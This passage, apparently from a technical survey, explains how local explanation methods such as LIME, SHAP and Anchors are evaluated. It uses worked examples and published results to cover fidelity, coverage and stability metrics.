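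Even ranking features by their exact Shapley values does not always give the best curve. Suppose that changing three features separately raises the output by 3, 2 and 1, but changing the first two together raises it by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Changing the features in that order raises the output by a total of 3, then 3.5, then 4.5. Changing the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, and so a larger area under the curve. Hama and colleagues show that this problem cannot arise if the model is an increasing function of a sum, as logistic regression is. With other models, a slightly worse area may reflect an interaction between features rather than a mistake in the explanation.

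### Predicting the size of the change

Curves and top-feature tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, also tests their size:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and $\phi$ is the list of feature scores. The product $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in the model's output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the bracket subtracts the real drop, so a perfect explanation scores zero.

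The distribution of $I$ matters as much as $\mu$ does for a surrogate. If $I$ deletes one feature at random, infidelity is the mean squared error from the start of this section. If $I$ always deletes all three, A predicts a drop of 2 and B predicts a drop of 1. The real drop is 1, so B gets a perfect score even though it ranks the features in the wrong order. Some benchmarks test the deletion of all features separately, under the name completeness, but methods whose scores add up to the right total by construction, such as exact Shapley values, pass automatically.

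The formula also assumes that the scores are slopes. At (1, 1, 1) this makes no difference, because the slope and the contribution are both 0.6. If $a$ is 2, deleting it lowers the output by 1.2, and multiplying the slope of 0.6 by the change of 2 gives the correct prediction. A method that reports contributions would correctly give $a$ a score of 1.2, but the formula would multiply that by 2 and predict 2.4. SHAP values are contributions, so a tester needs to divide each one by the feature's distance from the baseline before using infidelity.

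Yeh and colleagues also worked out which scores minimise infidelity:

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr]$$

For a linear model, the best attribution scores are the weights. For a nonlinear model, they depend on how the tester changes the input. With $f=x^2$ at $x=3$, the best score for tiny changes is 6, the slope at that point. If the tester instead sets $x$ to 0, the best score is 3, because the output falls by 9 over a distance of 3. A plain gradient gives 6 and would therefore be optimal on the first test but not the second.

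A simpler metric is the correlation between the features' scores and the drops from deleting each feature alone. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale, so A's doubled scores get a perfect 1, while B's get 0.70.

### Prediction gaps

Deletion is a drastic change. Prediction-gap metrics add a little random noise instead. In the version that Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use, the noise goes on every feature outside the top $k$:

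$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\mathbb{1}[i\notin\mathrm{top}_k]\;z_i,\quad z_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \mathrm{PGU}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl|f(x)-f(\tilde x_j)\bigr|$$

The tester adds noise to the unimportant features $m$ times and averages the resulting gaps in the model's predictions. The average gap should be small, because changing unimportant features shouldn't matter much. PGI, the counterpart for important features, adds noise to the top $k$ features instead, so a larger gap is better.

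Small noise keeps the altered inputs close to real ones, but it can miss large effects that appear only with bigger changes. Ana earns £28,000, and the bank's score changes only at £35,000. Noise with a standard deviation of £1,000 would almost never raise her income to £35,000, so the gap for income would be zero. With a standard deviation of £10,000, about a quarter of the draws would reach it. The tester can make Ana's income look unimportant by choosing a small $\sigma$. In their review, Velmurugan and colleagues found evidence that the scale and type of alteration affect fidelity results, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several noise levels.

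Dai and colleagues also compared explanation quality between population groups, using six methods on three datasets. Differences were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear, and they were most prominent in fidelity and brevity. A method with a good average gap could therefore still give poor explanations for one group.

The table gives A's and B's scores on the metrics so far, with $k=1$ and noise of 0.1.

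| Metric | Better score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| PGI | Higher | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| PGU | Lower | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Correlation with single drops | Higher | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Infidelity, single deletions | Lower | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Error in the total drop | Lower | 1.00 | 0 |

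Method A wins on seven of the nine fidelity metrics, but six of those seven use only the order of the scores. They mostly repeat the same finding, so the seven wins support A less than seven independent results would.

### What replaces a deleted feature

In practice, deleting a feature means replacing its value. Zero is a common choice, though it makes little sense for something like blood sugar. Other choices include the feature's mean, its value in another real case, and a random number, which *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) draws from a standard normal distribution.

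The choice of replacement value can leave a metric with nothing to measure. In the earlier example, $f=0.6a+0.3b+0.1c$, if the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and deleting a feature sets it to its mean of 0.5, every drop is 0 and every deletion curve is flat. The metric then cannot distinguish A from B, or either of them from an explanation that puts $c$ first. Squared error would give the best score to an explanation consisting entirely of zeros.

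Those zeros are correct as influences, and SHAP would return them too, because every feature is at its baseline. Contextual importance (CI) depends on how much the output could change as a feature moves across its range. If each feature can range from 0 to 1, the CIs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are also correct, since moving $a$ across its range would change the output by 0.6. A deletion test measures influence, so its failure to confirm these values does not show a fault in CI.

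The mismatch can even produce a bad score for correct CIs. At (0, 1, 1), setting $a$ to its mean raises the output by 0.3, and doing the same to $b$ and $c$ lowers it by 0.15 and 0.05. The CIs are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their correlation with the signed drops of −0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 is −0.81, but their correlation with the sizes of the changes is 1. CI has no sign, so only the comparison with sizes makes sense. LIME's coefficients have the same problem when they are slopes, since a slope doesn't depend on whether the feature is above or below its mean.

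Velmurugan and colleagues note that evaluators generally do not distinguish methods that report importance from those that report contributions. They think existing tests mostly treat importance as the right answer, but tests that replace features with their means treat contributions as the right answer. A fairer test of CI would try many values of each feature, including some the method had not sampled, and check whether the output ever leaves the range the method found.

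Hama and colleagues show how much the replacement values can matter on real data. They trained a neural network to predict invariant mass from 16 features of electron collisions at CERN, then ran insertion tests on 2,000 held-out collisions. The table compares scores using replacement values from a similar real collision with a very different prediction to scores using each feature's average. Higher scores are better.

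| Method | Similar real collision | Average values |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| Input × gradient | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Random order | −0.4 | 4.2 |

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from the replacement values to the case. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's slope at the case by its value. When the replacement values come from similar collisions, LIME scores close to Kernel SHAP and input × gradient scores poorly. When they are averages, LIME gets about half of Kernel SHAP's score and input × gradient comes second, far above LIME. Input × gradient probably rises because the researchers had standardised the features, so that every average was zero. Multiplying by a feature's value is then the same as multiplying by its distance from the average, which is the comparison this test makes.

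### When deletion creates impossible inputs

The average collision in that test could not happen, because an electron or positron has a charge of −1 or +1 and the average charge was close to 0. Many altered inputs are also impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in the census data and found that 72.9% of the results broke a physical rule, usually because a capital gain or loss became negative. For someone with zeros for both, symmetric noise makes at least one negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, and 73.2% of the results still broke a rule.

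LIME's own sampling did much better on a different set of six features, where only 0.2% of its inputs were physically impossible. But a detector flagged 35.9% of its inputs as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records, so an input can be physically possible and still be unlike the training data.

These out-of-distribution inputs make a drop in output ambiguous. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data. In one of Hama and colleagues' tests, the network responded so strongly to artificial collisions along the curve that the area exceeded 150 GeV, although the real masses ranged from 2 to 110 GeV. The explanation correctly identified the features that caused this response, but the result reveals little about how the network treats real collisions.

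A fidelity test that produces strange inputs is useful for studying how a model behaves on them. A bank explaining ordinary decisions should prefer replacement values from similar real applicants and check how many of the altered inputs could describe a real applicant.

### Removing features and retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a different remedy, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR:

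1. Explain the model's output for every training and test case.
2. In each case, replace the highest-scoring features, say the top 10%, with an uninformative value such as the mean.
3. Train a new model of the same type on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
5. Repeat with larger shares, and again with features chosen at random.

At each share $t$, the useful comparison is

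$$\mathrm{ROAR}(t)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{random}}(t)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{explanation}}(t)$$

Deleting the features that a good explanation ranks highest should remove more useful information than deleting random features, so the difference should be positive. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that earlier deletion tests altered only the test data. ROAR also trains a new model on data containing the replacement values, so those values are no longer unfamiliar at test time. A loss of accuracy is then better evidence that the deleted features contained useful information.

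However, ROAR tests a new model rather than the one the explanation describes. Suppose again that degrees coincide exactly with high incomes in the bank's records. After the tester removes income, the new model can use degrees instead and be just as accurate. Income would then seem unimportant, and an explanation that correctly named it would seem wrong. The 2018 paper acknowledges both difficulties, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions from a retrained model may not hold for the original.

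*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes Recursive ROAR to deal with such redundancy. The tester removes a few features, retrains the model, explains the new model, and then removes the features that now rank highest. In the bank's case, the tester would remove degrees next, and accuracy would finally fall. But the tester would then be scoring explanations of several models, and the bank uses only the first.

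Retraining can also let the model learn the answer from which values were replaced. Suppose an explanation method ranks debt highest for every refused applicant and income highest for every accepted one. After the replacement, every refused applicant has exactly average debt and every accepted one has exactly average income. The new model can predict the decision from which column contains the average, so its accuracy stays high even if the removed values were essential. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls this class information leakage.

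The later method ROAD fills the gaps with noisy estimates instead of a fixed value, which makes them harder to spot. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) says that ROAD also avoids retraining, and lists F-Fidelity and GOAR as further attempts to deal with out-of-distribution inputs. Another variant, Eval-X, trains a single extra model on data in which each feature has a 50% chance of being deleted. Because the deletions are random, the model can't learn to infer the class from them. Eval-X also needs far less computing, since one model can serve every explanation method, but that model is still not the original model.

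ROAR produced little useful information when Hama and colleagues tried it on tabular data. They compared Kernel SHAP with integrated gradients on the CERN data and on house prices in Bangalore, retraining at six levels of removal with five repeats. The error rose almost linearly as they went from keeping all features to removing them all. Removing the highest-ranked features raised the error about as much as removing the lowest-ranked ones.

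The researchers suggest that either both methods missed the important features or the remaining features could replace the removed ones. Redundancy is a plausible explanation for the CERN data, where only eight of the 16 features are independent and the rest can be calculated from them. Both methods had also done well in the insertion and deletion tests on the original networks. ROAR seems better suited to finding which features a dataset needs than to checking an explanation of a particular model.

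### Recent scores on tabular data

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons, covering 32 datasets and logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models. It tests LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its mean and reports the change in output. One of its metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, compares each method's feature scores with the changes in output when those features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1. Another, Selectivity, removes features in order of importance and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

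The results are grouped into ten bands by model accuracy. The table gives the range of the bands' average scores, counting only cases that all three models classified correctly.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation leads on Faithfulness Estimate largely because the method and the metric do almost the same thing. For $f=0.6a+0.3b+0.1c$, ablation returns the exact drops in output, so its correlation must be perfect. Pereira and colleagues point out this overlap and consider Selectivity a fairer way to compare ablation with the other two methods. On Selectivity, the three are nearly tied, differing by at most about 0.04 within a band. The large differences in the first column are therefore weak evidence of which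 method orders the features best.

LIME's low scores partly reflect how the researchers set it up. They used a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 samples per case, on datasets with an average of 93 features. LIME's default width for that many columns would be about 7.2, although the two widths are comparable only if the software measures distance the same way. With such a narrow kernel, few samples may have enough weight to affect the fit. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that the kernel width contributed to the low scores. If the coefficients were slopes, the sign problem described earlier would lower the scores further.

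SHAP also beat LIME on network-intrusion data. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces the top features with their means and correlates the size of each score with the change in output. For a neural network, the average correlations over four datasets were 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference input back through the network) and 0.28 for LIME. When the researchers took the rules of network protocols into account, SHAP barely changed, at 0.62, while integrated gradients fell to 0.43. LIME fell to −0.07, and its correlation changed sign on all four datasets. DeepLIFT rose slightly to 0.54, overtaking integrated gradients.

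SHAP and LIME sometimes have similar fidelity. On California house prices, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports an average rank-based fidelity of about 0.62 for SHAP, with similar results for LIME and about 0 for random scores. On wine quality, which has 11 correlated chemical features, SHAP scored only 0.20 to 0.35. Changing the dataset affected SHAP's fidelity more than switching between SHAP and LIME did on house prices, so a method's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another.

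In Hama and colleagues' insertion test on 391 Bangalore houses, Kernel SHAP scored 0.628, integrated gradients 0.572, DeepLIFT 0.548 and LIME 0.499. Plain gradients scored −0.093, slightly worse than the −0.020 for a random order, although they ranked first on OpenXAI when explanations were scored against a model's known coefficients. The insertion test replaces a house's features with those of another house, and a plain gradient does not depend on how much the two houses' features differ. Kernel SHAP's lead over integrated gradients was larger than its standard error of 0.007, but it disappeared in the deletion test, where the two methods scored 0.423 and 0.422. Kernel SHAP also used 120,000 samples per explanation, while integrated gradients used 500 steps.

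Changing only the inputs LIME learns from can greatly improve its score. In Burger's census experiment, LIME's own sampling gave a squared disagreement of 0.0172 on real neighbouring records. Fitting the surrogate to similar real records reduced this to 0.0064 and cut the error at the case being explained from 0.089 to 0.043. The improvement appeared in all ten splits of the data. Part of it is unsurprising because the test also used real records, and tests on unusual hypothetical applicants might not show the same benefit.

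## Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how many cases an explanation applies to, which a fidelity score leaves out because it measures only accuracy. An explanation of one patient's result may hold for thousands of other patients or for nobody else. Coverage is easiest to define for rules, because a rule lists conditions that anyone can check.

### Precision and coverage of a rule

Suppose a model rates 50 of 100 patients as high-risk for heart disease and the other 50 as low-risk. One of the high-risk patients is a 67-year-old man who gets chest pain when he exercises. The table shows four rules that could explain his rating.

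| Conditions | Patients who fit | High-risk among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the empty rule) | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chest pain during exercise | 36 | 34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Chest pain during exercise, and aged 60 or over | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The same as him on every feature | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Precision is the share of patients fitting the rule who get the same prediction as he does. Coverage is the share of all patients who fit the rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write them as

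$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case to explain, and $D$ is the distribution of other cases $z$. $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ fits the rule $A$ and 0 otherwise, and $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of cases that fit the rule.

Neither coverage nor precision means much alone. The empty rule has perfect coverage but explains nothing, and the last rule applies to only one man despite its perfect precision. Precision is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the precision of the empty rule. If the model rated 94 of the 100 patients high-risk, a rule with a precision of 0.94 would be no better than the empty rule.

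### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough:

$$\max_A\;\mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05, so a rule passes only if they can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 0.95. The search works like this:

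1. Divide numerical features into ranges and list the conditions that are true of the case. Make a candidate rule from each one.
2. Draw altered cases that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them, and count how many keep the original prediction. To save model runs, draw mainly for the candidates that are hardest to separate.
3. Keep the ten most precise candidates. If any of them pass the threshold, remember the one with the widest coverage.
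4. Add one more condition to each kept candidate, and discard any result whose coverage is no wider than that of the remembered rule.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain.

Discarding rules in step 4 is safe because adding a condition can never widen a rule's coverage. However, the guarantee applies only to precision, and the search can miss the rule with the widest coverage because it keeps only ten candidates each round.

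By the counts in the table, a threshold of 0.90 would select the chest-pain rule. Because of two patients, a threshold of 0.95 would add the age condition and cut coverage from 0.36 to 0.20.

Even 20 matches out of 20 would not satisfy the guarantee. If the true precision were 0.95, 20 matches in a row would happen 36% of the time, and it would take 59 in a row for that probability to fall below 5%. Anchors can test that many cases because it generates new ones instead of relying on the 20 patients.

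The guarantee also depends on the settings. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a faster version of the method, sets $\delta$ to 0.6, so the formula requires only 40% confidence. According to the *Anchors* documentation for Alibi, a software library, dividing features into ranges sometimes makes the precision threshold unreachable. Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage, even though it fails the threshold. A tester should therefore check every rule's precision.

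Cases near a decision boundary tend to get very narrow rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor had nine conditions, including country, race, sex and occupation. They concede that it shows little except that the prediction is close to the boundary, and that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

When a model gives nearly everyone the same prediction, the empty rule can pass the threshold with a coverage of 1. Averaging coverage over many empty rules will make the method look excellent, so a benchmark should count them separately.

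### How sampling changes both numbers

Suppose 40 of the 100 patients are 60 or over. Of these, 20 have chest pain during exercise, and the model rates all 20 high-risk. A clinic for older patients would measure a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.50 for the chest-pain rule. Of the 60 younger patients, 16 have the pain, and the model rates 14 of those high-risk. A clinic for younger patients would measure a precision of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.27 for the same rule and model.

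Precision also depends on how the method creates new cases. The formula uses only cases that fit the rule, but for tabular data Ribeiro and colleagues take any row and overwrite only the features in the rule. This records chest pain for all 100 patients, including the 64 who didn't have it. If the model rates 46 of those 64 altered patients high-risk, precision is (34 + 46)/100, or 0.80 instead of 0.94.

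Correlated features can cause such a gap. Real patients with chest pain may often have high blood pressure too, but many of the altered patients do not. Coverage stays at 0.36 because it is calculated from unaltered rows.

For text, the samples are variants of a single passage. One Alibi setting replaces each word with a placeholder half the time. A rule that requires two particular words then has a coverage of about 0.25, however common those words are in other texts, so its coverage doesn't measure how widely it applies outside that passage. For tabular data, a tester can avoid most of these problems by recomputing both scores on real held-out cases.

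### Mistaking a narrow rule for a general one

The rule "chest pain during exercise and aged 60 or over: high risk, precision 1.0" accounts for only 20 of the model's 50 high-risk ratings. Someone who sees only the rule and its precision may think that it describes how the model generally works, or that everyone else is low-risk, although 30 of the other 80 patients are rated high-risk. Printing "applies to 20 of 100 patients" beside the rule would make both mistakes less likely.

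People may still judge the limits of a rule better than the limits of feature scores. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output for new cases or answer "I don't know". After seeing one LIME explanation of an income prediction, students predicted the output for 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were right. After seeing one anchor rule, they predicted the output for only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were right.

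The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the income data, accuracy was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME, while on the reoffending data it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few students.

Precise rules can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with three datasets and four models and found conflicts in all 12 combinations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had thought conflicts unlikely. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. The check counts any logically possible input, so some of these conflicts may involve people who could not exist. Still, someone who collects anchors and treats them as general rules may find two that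 give opposite answers for the same person.

### Other meanings of coverage

Some researchers use "coverage" to mean recall. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025) defines a rule's coverage as the proportion of positive cases that it classifies correctly. If "positive" means rated high-risk, the chest-pain rule has a coverage of 34/50, or 0.68, compared with 0.36 under the Anchors definition.

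Coverage can also mean how much of the model's behaviour an explanation represents. Stefanowski calls this representativeness and asks whether an explanation covers enough of the training examples. A single local rule seldom does, so the property is better suited to sets of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues build such a set by repeatedly adding the anchor that covers the most new cases. On the reoffending data, one random anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average, while ten chosen this way covered about half. A set usually covers fewer cases than the total for its individual rules, because some cases fit more than one rule. If one rule fits 36 patients, another fits 30, and 10 patients fit both, the set covers 56.

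*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of Anchors, defines coverage as how often people think they can predict the model's output. The student experiment also measured this. A high score may reflect only overconfidence, as it did for the students who saw one LIME explanation.

Another meaning concerns the method instead of the explanation. Moustafa (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, counts the percentage of cases for which a method produces an explanation that meets a quality threshold. A method could score 100% with rules that each apply to one person. Moustafa combines this percentage, $V$, with the average number of features in an explanation, $C$:

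$$\mathrm{OPS}=\sqrt{(100-V)^2+C^2}-1$$

Lower scores are better. The formula penalizes each percentage point of unexplained cases as much as one additional feature. A bank that must give every refused applicant a reason would be unlikely to accept that trade-off.

Methods also differ in the models they can handle. Anchors suits classifiers because it counts identical predictions, which a house-price model would rarely produce. SHAP's TreeExplainer works only with tree-based models. For this kind of coverage, a list of supported models is more useful than a score.

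### Coverage for feature scores

LIME, SHAP and CIU don't state a region where their scores hold. (Anchors has the reverse limitation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats it as a boundary case because a rule has no score for each feature.) With LIME, a tester can create a region by applying the surrogate to other cases and counting those where its error is small. For Ana's refused loan, the results are:

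| Applicants | Model | LIME's surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt (Ana) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| High income, high debt | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| High income, low debt | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Each group contains a quarter of the applicants. If the tester accepts errors of up to 0.05, the explanation has a coverage of 0.75. A limit of 0.03 reduces this to 0.25, and a limit of 0.10 raises it to 1, so the tester needs to choose the limit in advance. Shapley values and CIU's two numbers don't provide a formula for predicting other cases, so this approach doesn't work for them directly.

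Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors in a similar way. They simulated a user who relied on LIME's surrogate only when it gave a probability above a cut-off, and tuned the cut-off until LIME's average precision matched that of Anchors. The table shows the range over three models for each dataset.

| Dataset | Precision of Anchors | Coverage of Anchors | Coverage of LIME at that precision |
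|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% to 96.2% | 7.6% to 10.7% | 17.3% to 21.6% |
| Reoffending | 93.4% to 95.8% | 1.1% to 6.8% | 1.5% to 17.3% |
| Loans | 96.7% to 99.7% | 16.6% to 28.6% | 5.4% to 12.2% |

LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons, but a real user couldn't achieve this coverage because choosing the cut-off required knowing the test results. When the simulated user applied LIME to every case, precision fell to between 66% and 81%.

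*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) turns a rule into feature scores by giving each feature the share of the data that its condition excludes. In the patient example, chest pain gets 0.64 and age gets 0.60. These scores measure how rare a condition is, which may have little to do with its effect on the model. A condition that only two patients in 100 meet would get 0.98 even if it barely improved the rule's precision. The conversion alone could therefore make these scores disagree with SHAP values.

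### Recent results for rule-based methods

Some benchmarks of rule-based explanations leave out coverage. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) tested Anchors and LORE, two rule-based methods, on three tabular datasets. Fidelity ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 for Anchors and from 0.81 to 0.98 for LORE. Without coverage, readers can't tell whether LORE's more consistent fidelity came with rules that apply to more instances or fewer.

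State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) report both numbers in *REASONX*. Their tool, also called REASONX, takes its rules from a small decision tree that imitates the model. They compared it with Anchors on 100 people from the Adult income dataset. The table gives the results for a tree three levels deep. The last column is REASONX's coverage multiplied by the share of people who got a rule, so people without a rule count as zero.

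| Required precision | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage | REASONX: precision | REASONX: coverage | REASONX: people given a rule | REASONX: adjusted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.964 | 0.607 | 81% | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.893 | 0.225 | 0.974 | 0.645 | 76% | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 70% | 0.49 |

As the required precision rises, Anchors' rules become narrower, as expected, while REASONX's seem to become wider. State and colleagues attribute this widening to REASONX giving fewer people a rule. The increase disappears in the adjusted figures, which supports their explanation. REASONX still covers at least twice as many people as Anchors, but its precision scores may be higher because it gives no rule where its tree is unsure or disagrees with the model. Anchors always returned a rule, but its average precision fell below the required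 level at 0.90 and 0.95.

Anchors' coverage here is about twice what Ribeiro and colleagues found on the same dataset. The base rate probably explains part of the difference. They balanced the two income groups, whereas about 76% of people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less. For a prediction of low income, the empty rule already has a precision close to 0.80, so a broad rule can easily meet that threshold.

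Making a method faster can also reduce its coverage. MAnchors reuses parts of earlier rules instead of starting each search from scratch. When Yu and colleagues used it to explain how the language model Llama 3 judged film reviews, the average time fell from 513 seconds to 59, but coverage slipped from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. With Gemma 2, a smaller language model, the method was 4.6 times as fast on another set of reviews, but coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues describe the change as modest, though the rules applied to about a quarter fewer of the sampled texts.

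## Measuring stability

An explanation that is faithful and covers enough cases can still change for no good reason. Testers use "stability" for three different checks for such changes. They compare two explanations of the same refusal by the same model, explanations for two nearly identical applicants, or explanations for one applicant before and after retraining the model.

Stability can be measured across repeated runs, similar applicants, or retrained models. Explanations should clearly match only across repeated runs, where the input and model stay the same and any difference is noise from the explanation method. Similar applicants may deserve different explanations if the model treats them differently, and a retrained model may use other features. A benchmark should therefore report the three results separately.

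### Comparing repeated runs

The simplest metric is the standard deviation of each feature's score over $R$ runs. To get one number for a whole explanation, testers compare every pair of runs and take the average:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(\phi^{(a)},\phi^{(b)}\bigr)$$

Here $\phi^{(a)}$ is the list of feature scores from run $a$. For the similarity, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the cosine, which ignores the overall size of the scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on their order.

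Measured stability depends on the choice of similarity measure. Suppose two runs give three features the scores (0.30, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.28, 0.30, 0.02). The cosine similarity is 0.998, but the rank correlation is 0.5 because the top two features swap places. An applicant who asked for the main reason for a decision would get a different answer from each run.

When people see only a short list of features, the tester can compare the lists directly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct features that appear in both lists. Two top-three lists that share two features contain four distinct features, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

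Short lists also overlap by chance. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, correct for this with

$$1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i^2}{\frac kd\left(1-\frac kd\right)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the length of the list, and $s_i^2$ is the variance over runs of a marker that is 1 when feature $i$ makes the list and 0 when it doesn't. If two runs share one of their top two features, the score is 0 when there are only four features, because random lists would overlap as much. With 100 features, the same overlap scores 0.49.

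The same paper scores the stability of the feature weights with $1-\frac1d\sum_i\sigma_i^2/|\mu_i|$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $i$'s weight. This score depends on the units of the weights. A single feature with a mean weight of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.98, although its weight typically varies by as much as its own size. Expressing the same weights in percentage points changes the score to −1. The score is therefore a poor way to compare LIME with SHAP when their weights have different units.

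Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking readers can trust the order. They run a method many times and measure how far the distributions of any two features' scores are from overlapping, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A ranking is $k$-stable if every pair among its top $k$ features reaches a chosen threshold. For two normal distributions with means $\Delta$ apart and a shared standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is

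$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scores that average 0.30 and 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.02, are 0.81 apart. Doubling the standard deviation reduces this to 0.55. A low $k$ isn't always the method's fault, though, because two features that matter equally have no true order.

### Comparing similar inputs

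The usual metric for similar inputs is the local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest result near the case:

$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert x-x'\rVert<\epsilon}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart and their explanations are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The explanations are $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.141$ apart, so the ratio of explanation distance to input distance is about 1.41. Trying more neighbours can raise the maximum ratio but never lower it, so every method must be tested with the same number of neighbours.

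This ratio also depends on units. If a method reported the same scores in percentage points, its ratio would be 141. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore proposed the relative measures that OpenXAI uses. Relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x-x')/x\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero, and $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class. Relative representation stability uses the change in the model's internal values as the denominator, and relative output stability uses the change in its output. Lower values indicate greater stability for all three measures.

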